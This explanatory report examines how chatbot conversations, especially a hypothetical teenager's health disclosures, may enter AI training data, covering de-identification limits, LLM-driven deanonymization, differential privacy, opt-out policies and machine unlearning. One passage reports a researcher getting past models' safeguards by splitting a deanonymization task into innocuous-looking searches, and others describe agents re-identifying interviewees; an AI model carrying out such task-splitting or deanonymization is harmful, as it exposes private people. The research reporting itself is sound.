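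Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes names, places smaller than a state, dates other than years, contact details, record and account numbers, photographs and exact ages over 89. The last item is anything else that could uniquely identify the person. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under expert determination, a qualified expert uses statistical methods to conclude that the risk of identification is very small, according to *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Safe Harbor is easier to automate, because software can look for listed items but can't easily judge the risk in a particular set of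 records.

Safe Harbor bans zip codes and full birth dates partly because the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that sex, birth date and zip code together single out about 87 percent of Americans. But the list does not include diagnoses, medicines, occupations, sex or ages under 90. If a record comes from a state of 2 million people, about the size of Nebraska, and mentions a condition that affects one person in 50,000, it could belong to only about 40 people.

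2,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 40 people with the condition

40 ÷ 2 = 20 people of the same sex

20 ÷ 18 five-year age bands = about 1 person

This assumes that the condition is equally common in both sexes and at all ages, which is true of few diseases. Someone would also need to know who in the state has the condition, as relatives, colleagues and readers of local news often do. Sweeney matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to one record each in hospital data from Washington State. The data had no names or addresses but included the hospital, diagnosis and doctor.

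A common condition can also identify someone if the place is small enough. Suppose the invented 15-year-old who told a chatbot about her self-harm is one of 90 girls in her year at Corbel Lane, and that she takes an antidepressant, as one in 30 of them does. Only three girls would fit that description, so her privacy would depend heavily on whether the software removed her school's name.

### Identifiers that the software misses

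Older de-identification tools look words up in lists of names and places and use rules to find patterns such as phone numbers. Newer ones are models trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Researchers report a tool's recall (the share of identifiers it finds) and its precision (the share of its removals that were identifiers).

*Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023) compared six de-identification tools on six collections of clinical notes. In nursing notes from a Boston hospital, one trained model found 39 percent of the names, while two dictionary tools found 97 percent. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) cites this result as evidence that trained models perform unevenly on unfamiliar notes.

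However, the comparison gave the dictionary tools an advantage, because one had been developed on those same nursing notes and the other on notes from the same hospital. Both kinds of tool can miss many names in records from a new source. In radiology reports from a children's hospital in Toronto, the two dictionary tools found only 50 and 57 percent of the names, and the trained models found 14 and 16 percent.

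Place names are especially hard to detect. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested four large language models on 1,381 notes from Stanford, and none found more than 66 percent of the locations. A smaller model trained on Stanford notes found 79 percent of the hospital names there but 39 percent in an older collection from elsewhere. Personal names can also be hard to detect. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models it trained found 99 percent of identifiers in familiar notes with American-style names but did substantially worse with names and other identifiers from other cultures.

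*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital to show how local knowledge helps with de-identification. The researchers gave eight language models a prompt describing the Safe Harbor categories. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed 96 percent of the 5,322 identifiers that the hospital's annotators had marked. TiDE, a purpose-built tool from Stanford, removed 76 percent, although the researchers ran it without the list of patients' details that it normally uses.

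Even at 96 percent, the model missed 211 identifiers, or about two per note. Sixty-one of them were local terms, mostly abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital and the names of its buildings. A prompt based on HIPAA's list doesn't identify "TCH" as a place. When the researchers named these kinds of identifier in the prompt, the model caught 48 of the 61, but it also deleted more ordinary medical text, which lowered precision from 88 to 81 percent. Precision rose to 83 percent when they added examples of text to keep.

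The annotators had missed identifiers too. The models flagged 414 items that were not in the reference labels, and these counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all were real identifiers. When the researchers corrected the labels on the ten notes with the most disagreement, the original prompt's recall on those notes fell from 97 to 85 percent.

They had chosen those ten notes because the labels looked worst, so the drop would be smaller in a typical note. They had also written the improved prompts after studying errors in the same 100 notes, which inflated the prompts' scores. But in any test of this kind, an identifier that both the annotators and the software overlook isn't counted as missed, so published recall figures are probably too high.

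Burkin ran several tools on two collections of real hospital notes with realistic fake identifiers, and on medical search queries written by GPT-4o. The first three columns show recall.

| Tool | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries | Synthetic queries | Precision in nursing notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's most cautious combination of tools | 99% | 95% | over 99% | 54% |
| Stanford/Penn trained model | 96% | 74% | over 99% | 64% |
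| Philter (rules and dictionaries) | 91% | 99% | 97% | 7% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 33% | 29% | 70% | 59% |

OpenAI's filter had caught 98 percent of what it should have caught on a standard test set. Part of the gap may come from the filter's narrower categories, which leave out hospital names, and from Burkin's use of its default setting. Burkin's own tool had an advantage because its prompt contained examples based on errors in other notes from the nursing collection. Still, a developer who relied on the 98 percent figure when cleaning medical text would badly overestimate how much the filter catches.

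Having a language model check its own work is also unsafe. When Burkin asked the model to review the identifiers it had found, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the real ones.

### When the story identifies the person

Notes stripped of identifiers can still contain clues to a patient's identity. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Philter to de-identify 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then trained a small language model to predict the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and neighborhood income, and the month and year of the note, from the remaining text. An attacker with a list of all the hospital's patients could use these predictions to narrow the list to a small group and pick one person at random.

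At best, this attack chose the right patient in 0.34 percent of attempts, or about 1 in 300. Always guessing the most common value for each fact succeeded about once in 11,000 attempts. The model predicted the borough with an AUROC of 0.78 from the scrubbed notes, 0.83 from the originals and 0.59 from the diagnosis alone, where 0.5 is chance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that perfect de-identification is impossible, because the medical content that makes a note useful also carries information about who the patient is.

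Their argument is sound in principle, but a success rate of one in 300 is modest, and the attack requires a complete patient list. The researchers also tried many ways of narrowing the list and reported the best result. Philter misses some identifiers, so the model may have used clues that better software would have removed. However, the model was small by current standards and could not search the web.

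Language models can also infer facts that a writer never states. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had models infer Reddit users' locations, occupations, incomes and other traits from their comments. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. One user mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning at a junction. This suggested that the user lived in Melbourne, and removing place names would not have hidden the clue.

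Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, argue that large language models mostly identify people from clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but at far lower cost. They tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent, and about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had not tried to hide their identity, so they were easier to find than most people who post under a pseudonym.

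Interviews are closer to chats. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 scientists who had mentioned published work and matched six of them to specific publications, for less than $0.50 each. Some were theses, which have a single author, so a match points to one person. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the task into searches that looked harmless.

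Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." However, the interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you", which could reasonably have led them to expect anonymity.

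Researchers have since tried to identify more of the participants. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 transcripts and verified 43 matches. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53, some of them narrowed only to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. These last two counts are 3 to 4 percent of the participants. The researchers had no list of true identities, so they judged the matches by how well the details fitted.

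Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to their own web pages. The best models identified 47 to 48 percent of them. Three open models identified 15 to 28 percent without searching the web, using only what they had learned about these people in training. So memorized public facts can help a model identify the person behind a text it has never seen.

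The researchers then took 143 interviews that at least one of 12 model set-ups had identified and tried several ways of protecting them.

| Protection | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names and similar items masked | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text reworded | 45.9% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |
| Model told not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

After masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3 percent of these interviews. The software had changed only 0.42 percent of the characters, because a job, a project and a time span can identify someone without containing many names. Even false details did not always prevent identification, since some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The instruction to protect privacy reduced identification most on average, but someone running an open model can omit it.

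These percentages do not apply to the general public. Wen and Li chose people with a public profile, and the 143 interviews were ones a model could already identify. The girl has probably published nothing about her illness, so a stranger's web search might find nothing, but a classmate already knows most of what the models had to search for.

### Why chats are harder to clean than records

A hospital knows its patients' names, birth dates and addresses, so its software can search the notes for them. A chatbot maker may know the account holder's name and email address, but it has no list of the parents, partners and classmates whom users also write about. A hospital can also configure its software to recognize local abbreviations and buildings, as Palacios and colleagues did. No company could do the same for every school, sports team and workplace that its users mention.

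Chats are also less uniform than medical notes. They contain slang, spelling mistakes and many languages, and the model that screened the donated ChatGPT histories missed disclosures in Hausa. Identifying details may be spread over months. If one conversation mentions a twin brother, another a swimming club and a third the sertraline, a filter that checks each message separately will miss that together they point to one girl. Li also found that follow-up questions in the interviews drew out details that were identifying only in combination.

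Filters are also harder to test on chats than on hospital notes. Burkin had hospital notes with marked identifiers but only artificial medical queries, generated by GPT-4o. Several tools found nearly all the identifiers in those queries. Real chats are probably more difficult, because people write differently from GPT-4o.

Developers' statements about their own filtering do not show how well it works. OpenAI and Google both say they detach chats from accounts, but that does not remove a name the user has typed. Burkin tested only the public version of OpenAI's filter, so the results do not show how much the internal version misses in the company's own training data.

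### Limiting the effect of one record

De-identification changes the text, whereas differential privacy changes the training. It ensures that the finished model would be almost the same if any one record had been missing from the data. For two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models, the training method must satisfy

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D′* gives a model in *S*) + δ

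Epsilon (ε) sets how much the two probabilities may differ, and smaller values give stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases that break this limit, and the calculations below omit it. If both are zero, the record has no effect.

In the usual method of training with differential privacy, the program calculates separately how each record would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together, adds random noise and then updates the model. A pattern shared by thousands of records survives the noise because those records all push the parameters in the same direction. The noise can hide a detail that appears in only one record, such as the name of the school one girl attends.

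Epsilon also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose someone believes that the odds of a person's record being in the training data are 1 to 100. After examining the model, the attacker's odds can be at most e^ε times higher. With an epsilon of 2, that factor is 7.4, which gives odds of 7.4 to 100 and a probability of

7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 100) = about 7 percent

With an epsilon of 8, the factor is 2,981, and the same calculation gives 97 percent.

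| Epsilon | Highest possible odds | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 100 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 100 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 to 100 | 35% |
| 8 | 2,981 to 100 | 97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks are usually much less successful. An epsilon of 8 means only that the mathematical guarantee does not rule out identifying the people in the training data with 97 percent confidence, not that anyone can do so. The protection may still be good in practice, but the developer would have to show that with extraction tests.

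Differential privacy does not prevent inference from general knowledge, such as guessing that someone has depression because they mention sertraline. It also does not hide a fact that many people have written about.

### Protecting a message or a person

The guarantee applies to whatever the developer counts as one record. If that is a single text sequence, a person who contributed several sequences gets weaker protection. For *k* sequences, the standard limit is

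epsilon for the person = *k* × epsilon for one sequence

If each sequence has an epsilon of 2, a user who wrote two sequences has a combined epsilon of 4, and a user who wrote four has an epsilon of 8, for which the limit in the table is 97 percent. A user who wrote fifty has an epsilon of 100, at which the guarantee provides no meaningful protection. To give this user an overall epsilon of 2, the developer would need an epsilon of 0.04 for each sequence.

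A better approach is to treat everything one user has written as a single record and limit how much each user can affect the model. This usually requires more noise, or many more users to offset the noise. It would protect the girl even if she wrote about her self-harm every week, but it wouldn't cover what her friends tell the chatbot about her.

Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy, in September 2025. The training used an epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Given 50-token openings from its training data, the model showed no detectable memorization, but Google found it only about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee also covers individual sequences rather than people, so the same method would not adequately protect a frequent chatbot user.

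A company that uses chats only in post-training could limit the loss by applying differential privacy only at that stage and pre-training on public text as usual. It would still have to choose whether to protect each message separately or all of a user's messages together.

Miranda and colleagues tried to make the text private before training. They replaced the words in 102 notes from Dutch intensive care patients with randomly chosen alternatives, favoring words with similar meanings. With an epsilon of 32 or less, the notes became nearly useless for training software to recognize drugs and disorders. They were most useful at around 512, although the researchers acknowledge that the theoretical protection fades above 10. These values apply to individual words, so they are not comparable with VaultGemma's.

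The results improved when a language model removed identifiers before random replacement. Only these combined methods kept the share of surviving identifiers below 10 percent, and they usually preserved more useful medical information than random replacement alone. But at the high epsilons that kept the notes useful, most of the protection came from the language model's redaction, which has no mathematical guarantee.

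## What opting out and deleting can and cannot undo

Only a company can filter its training data or add noise to its training. Users can use a setting that keeps their chats out of training, and they can delete chats. Neither does much about chats already used for training, and the setting helps only people who know it exists.

### What six companies' policies allowed

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to find out what the companies do with chats by default. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect the notices that new users see. They then coded the text by hand, using a scheme based mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest state privacy law in the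 United States. A second researcher reviewed each person's coding. They needed six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. This is well supported for every company except Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chat window that the company may review and keep conversations to improve its AI models. They also concluded that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep some or all chats indefinitely, and that four of the six appear to train on children's chats.

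The conclusion about children is much less certain. Google said it trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers found no explicit statement about training on children's chats and inferred it from 13-year-olds being able to open accounts. But their summary table lists Amazon as not allowing accounts at that age. Microsoft said it did not train on signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic did not accept users under 18, although it did not verify ages.

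A policy shows what a company reserves the right to do, so we can't tell from the audit whether any particular chat was used for training. Policies also change quickly, and several changed during the study.

### The defaults since then

Anthropic made the biggest change. Until September 2025 it trained on chats only if users had opted in. It then switched to training on them unless users disable the setting, as Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they could not continue using Claude without choosing. A pop-up gives better notice than a line in a privacy policy, but someone who clicks through without changing the setting still allows training.

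The table gives the companies' own more recent terms where possible. The entries for Meta and Amazon are what King and colleagues found in 2025.

| Company | Training on consumers' chats | How to stop it | How long it normally keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default, even for paying individuals | Training setting or temporary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
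| Google | On by default for adults | "Keep Activity" setting or temporary chats | 18 months, or 72 hours with the setting off |
| Anthropic | On unless the user disables it | Training setting or incognito chats | Up to 5 years for training, or 30 days with the setting off |
| Microsoft | On unless the user opts out | Training setting | 18 months |
| Meta | On by default | No clear method | No fixed limit |
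| Amazon | Apparently on by default | None specified | No fixed limit |

AI companies, including OpenAI, usually don't train on business customers' data by default. King and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system in which consumers have to ask for the privacy that organizations get automatically.

OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions and connected medical data. When the company launched it in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. The promise does not cover health questions typed into an ordinary chat, so the invented 15-year-old who told a general-purpose chatbot about her self-harm and her sertraline would depend on the ordinary training setting.

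The companies say they want chats because real use shows them what their models get wrong. OpenAI says training on conversations makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic expects it to improve its models' coding and reasoning, and to help its safety systems flag fewer harmless conversations. Microsoft told users that more varied chats would help its chatbot, Copilot, understand regional languages and cultural references.

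These benefits are plausible, and models did improve in experiments with real WildChat conversations. Including health chats might help too, since a model trained on how teenagers write about self-harm might respond better to teenagers who write about it. But this is a reason to ask permission, because a company could get some of the same benefit from users who agreed. King and colleagues also object to the name of OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think makes people feel guilty for refusing. They add that the companies describe the benefits of sharing but not the risks.

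### Who controls a teenager's setting

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of the chatbot with study tools and stricter limits on harmful content. Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved users into this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The announcement mentions a reminder not to upload sensitive images but does not state whether OpenAI trains on teenagers' chats.

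If a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent controls the training setting. In early August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed training as off by default for linked teenagers. By late November, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as on. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference on either help page, so it is unclear whether the company changed its practice or corrected an error. For a teenager without a linked parent, *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists the usual default for personal accounts, which is on, and mentions no exception for age.

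A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's can see the setting but can't change it. The girl could ask a parent to turn training off, which might lead to questions about what she has been telling the chatbot. She could also unlink the accounts, but OpenAI would notify the parent. When she turns 18, she will gain control of the setting, but it will not change automatically.

Linking a parent's account to a teenager's does not let the parent read the teenager's chats. If trained reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm, OpenAI may alert the parent without including the conversation. Parents can also switch off the Health feature. Doing so deletes the medical data synced to it but keeps existing chats, and the teenager can still ask health questions elsewhere in ChatGPT.

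Google turns its Keep Activity setting on by default only for adults and does not offer it to children under 13. It advises parents to tell these children not to share their school's name or discuss personal problems with Gemini. The girl's message did both, which suggests that such advice can achieve little once someone is in distress.

### What the training setting leaves out

Even after a user opts out, the company may keep or use some of her chats.

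- If someone sends feedback about Gemini with Keep Activity off, Google also collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including any files in them. It may use all of this to improve its models and keep it for up to three years. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation that a user rates.
- Companies also keep chats for safety reasons. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats that its software flags as breaking its rules for up to two years, and the scores from that check for up to seven. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* warns that it may still use flagged chats to improve its internal safety models after a user opts out.
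- Reviewed copies of Gemini chats remain after deletion because Google has already disconnected them from the user's account. At Meta, according to a news report that King and colleagues cite, contract workers who reviewed chats said they routinely saw information that identified users.
- Opting out of training is often narrower than it sounds. Microsoft may still use Copilot conversations for general product improvements and advertising. Google's settings do not stop it from turning chats into anonymized data to improve its services.
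- One switch may not cover everything. OpenAI has a separate control for voice data, and if a user opts out while signed out, it saves her choice only in that browser. Anyone who imports old chats into Gemini from another chatbot makes them available for Google's training too, unless she has changed Google's setting.

In September 2026 some ChatGPT users reported that their training setting had switched back on. These reports alone do not prove there was a fault or show how many people it affected. A signed-out user could get the same impression by changing browsers.

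### When a court overrides deletion

A court can also order a company to keep chats that users have deleted. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers later argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of people using ChatGPT to read articles without paying. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would normally have deleted.

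The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and most developers using OpenAI's API, but not the Enterprise or Edu versions. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. For several months, someone who deleted a conversation about an abortion or a suicide attempt could no longer count on OpenAI erasing it within 30 days.

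In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. Later in the same litigation, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

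The preservation order required OpenAI to keep deleted chats but did not allow it to train on them, and the company said that only a small legal and security team could access them. Deletion promises usually have an exception for legal obligations, and users can't know in advance when a court order will trigger it.

### Opting out in July

The order of events matters more than most users would expect. Suppose that in January a woman starts telling a chatbot about her illness. The company trains a model in May, she opts out in July, and the company releases the model in August. In October it starts training another.

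| Her chats | Model trained in May and released in August | Model whose training starts in October |
|---|---|---|
| January until training in May | May be included, whatever she chooses in July | Anthropic promises to exclude them; OpenAI and Google make that promise only for later chats |
| After that, until she opts out in July | Too late to be included | The same |
| After she opts out | Too late to be included | Excluded, apart from exceptions such as feedback |

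The August model is new to her, but its training finished before she opted out. Anthropic states that opting out does not remove data from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress. The same would be true at any company. The company may continue to offer the August model for months or years.

The companies differ more over the October model. Anthropic says it will stop using both new and previously stored chats in future training. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, and opting out on ChatGPT does not delete her earlier ones. Google's promise also concerns future chats. An OpenAI or Google user who wants to keep her earlier chats out of the next model would therefore need to delete them as well as opt out. Even then, deletion may not remove a copy that the company has already separated from her account.

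### When someone else tells the chatbot

Even if the girl opted out before sending any messages, details of her self-harm could still enter training data. Her mother might ask a chatbot how to help a 15-year-old who takes sertraline and has started hurting herself again. A friend might paste in the girl's text messages and ask what to reply. Their settings would determine whether a company could train on those conversations, and the girl might never learn that they existed.

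Google acknowledges that it processes information users provide about other people. It asks users to get permission before recording someone in a live conversation, and to upload only content they have the right to use. These rules make the user responsible for the other person's privacy without giving that person a setting of their own. A worried parent is unlikely to ask permission before seeking advice.

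People who don't use a chatbot can sometimes contact the company. Anthropic has a procedure for privacy requests about personal data in its training material, such as text from public websites. This could help someone who has found a web page about herself. It is much less useful for a private chat, because she would have to know the chat existed and the company would have to find it. If the mother wrote only "my daughter", searching for the girl's name would not find the chat.

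Several people may also describe the same events, giving a model more versions to learn from. If the girl, her mother and two friends all write about her self-harm, the girl's opt-out removes only her own version. The others can still protect her by leaving out her school and other identifying details, or by using a temporary chat.

### Why a trained model is hard to clean

The surest way to remove a chat's influence is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, this could mean repeating months of work and paying a very large computing bill. Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to destroy whole models, but no developer could retrain a frontier model for every deletion request.

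Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a method in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. They divided the training data into separate parts, trained a small model on each and combined the models' answers. If the data are in 100 parts, a deletion request requires retraining only one model. But each model learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate. With hundreds of millions of users, deletion requests would also soon affect every part.

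King and colleagues point to a more recent design from the Allen Institute for AI, which lets data owners decide when a model can use their data. That could suit a hospital contributing a large collection of records, but it would be hard to give every chatbot user a separate part of the model.

Most research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used, therefore looks for an approximate solution. The simplest method runs training in reverse, changing the parameters to increase the model's prediction error on the text that it should forget:

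new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of the error on that text

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and ordinary training uses a minus sign instead of the plus. If the program takes too many such steps, the model also loses much of its ability to write English. Researchers therefore usually add a second goal and minimize

error on texts to keep − *λ* × error on texts to forget

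where *λ* sets how strongly the program pursues forgetting. A high value damages the model, while a low one leaves more of the unwanted text behind.

The proper way to check a deletion is to compare the model with one that never trained on the text. A model that no longer repeats the text may have learned only to avoid saying it. And if the model assigns the girl's sentence a far lower probability than similar sentences, an attacker could guess that someone had tried to remove it.

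Maini, Feng and colleagues tested unlearning methods in *TOFU* (2024). They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on them. They then tried to make the models forget between 2 and 20 of the authors, and compared the results with models fine-tuned only on the others. None of the methods matched those models closely enough to count as effective.

Later studies found that material a model was supposed to forget can return easily. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded models' parameters after unlearning, a routine way to make models run on cheaper computers. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general usefulness, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before rounding, and 83 percent after rounding to four bits per parameter.

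This happens because these methods change each parameter only slightly. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding it to one decimal place gives 0.3, the same value as without unlearning.

Further training can also restore unlearned knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The new training data doesn't have to contain the unlearned text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues took a model that had supposedly unlearned the text of the Harry Potter books and trained it on general encyclopedia information about the series. The model then reproduced passages from the novels again.

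These attacks mostly require access to the model's parameters, so they are a greater danger for models that anyone can download than for a closed chatbot. They also involve knowledge that the models had clearly learned, while a single message may leave so little trace that there is almost nothing to remove. But if a company says it has unlearned someone's health disclosure, it would need to test the model after rounding its parameters and training it further before the person could rely on the claim.

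### The value of opting out early

Keeping text out of training is much more effective than removing its influence later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues showed this on a large scale in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents about dangerous biology from a web collection and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the missing subject. The gap between this result and the experiment in which 16 steps were enough is too large to dismiss, although the experiments differed and the numbers aren't directly comparable.

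If the girl's chats are excluded from training, her diagnosis might still be easy to guess from other facts, but no attack can extract a sentence that the model never trained on, in her words or anyone else's. An early opt-out provides this protection without relying on a filter to recognize "Corbel Lane" as a school or on an unlearning method that may not last.

Opting out can also reduce the danger from stored data. At Anthropic, it shortens storage from as much as five years to 30 days, and at Google from 18 months to 72 hours, with some exceptions. The ChatGPT images that OpenAI's agents posted online came from users who had not opted out of training. On ChatGPT, though, saved chats stay in the user's history until she deletes them, whatever her training setting.

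For a single sensitive question, a temporary or incognito chat is often the simplest choice, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not train on such chats by default. The user has to choose it before she starts typing. OpenAI may still keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one under her usual training setting.

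## Surveys of what teenagers tell chatbots and know about training

Recent surveys show roughly how many teenagers confide in chatbots, but researchers have hardly tested what teenagers know about how their words are later used.

### How many teenagers seek support

In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 percent of the teenagers used chatbots and 12 percent had used them to "get emotional support or advice". The share who had sought such support or advice was 21 percent among Black teenagers, 13 percent among Hispanic teenagers and 8 percent among White teenagers.

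A few months earlier, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media, had surveyed 1,060 teenagers of the same ages about AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or character. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, report that 72 percent had tried one. That is more than the share who used any chatbot in Pew's later survey, so some teenagers probably counted ordinary homework help, a possibility Robb and Mann acknowledge. Their definition also included ChatGPT when someone used it as a companion. But their figure for emotional or mental health support, 12 percent of all teenagers, matches Pew's.

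Two surveys led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organization, covered people aged 12 to 21. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that 13.1 percent had asked AI for help when feeling low or anxious. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that the figure was 19.2 percent by November 2025. *Convenience Drives Teen Generative AI Use* (2025), by the nonprofit Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), surveyed only teenagers who already used generative AI and found that 42 percent had talked to a chatbot about their feelings.

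| Survey | Who answered | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, February–March 2025 | 1,058 people aged 12–21 | Sought "advice or help" from AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | 1,060 teenagers aged 13–17 | Used AI companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17 | Used chatbots to get emotional support or advice | 12% |
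| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12–21 | Asked a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| FOSI, 2025 | 1,000 AI users aged 15–18 | Talked to a chatbot about their feelings | 42% |

McBain's totals include young adults, who use chatbots this way more often than minors do. The rate for minors, *r*, can be calculated from the published figures. In the first survey, people aged 18 to 21 made up 37.0 percent of the weighted sample, and 22.2 percent of them had sought such advice. In the second, the figures were 40.4 and 24.1 percent.

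0.370 × 22.2 + 0.630 × *r* = 13.1, so *r* = about 8 percent

0.404 × 24.1 + 0.596 × *r* = 19.2, so *r* = about 16 percent

Use among minors therefore seems to have doubled in about nine months. Part of the rise may come from the wording, since the second survey added "stressed", which many teenagers often feel. The first estimate is also uncertain because only 147 people aged 18 to 21 took part.

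Adults also turn to chatbots for support. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of US adults, one in ten used them for emotional support (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, it was one in five (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

None of these questions separates a health disclosure from a passing worry. A teenager who asks how to calm down before an exam counts as seeking support, while one who asks whether sertraline causes weight gain might not. The questionnaire for *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) is more precise because it has separate items on physical health advice and mental health advice. For this study, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed nearly 2,850 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France in late 2025. Google sponsored the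 study, and the lead researcher has been a paid consultant to Google. Daily chatbot use was higher in Brazil (46 percent) than in the United States (36 percent), so American rates of confiding in chatbots may not apply elsewhere.

### What they count as personal

Common Sense Media asked teenagers who use AI companions whether they had shared "personal or private information (e.g., real name, location, secrets)". Twenty-four percent said yes, which is about 17 percent of all the teenagers surveyed. Robb and Mann report that 13 percent of these users had done so once or twice, 8 percent occasionally and 4 percent frequently.

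The question covers both first names and secrets, so the answers don't show how many teenagers had revealed anything about their health. It may also miss some who had. The invented 15-year-old who told a chatbot about her self-harm did not give her name, and she might answer no if she thinks personal information means the things online safety lessons warn about. FOSI's much higher figure for talking about feelings suggests that many teenagers think of it this way, although its sample was older and included only AI users.

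A third of the companion users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI instead of a person. Twelve percent said they used companions because they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family.

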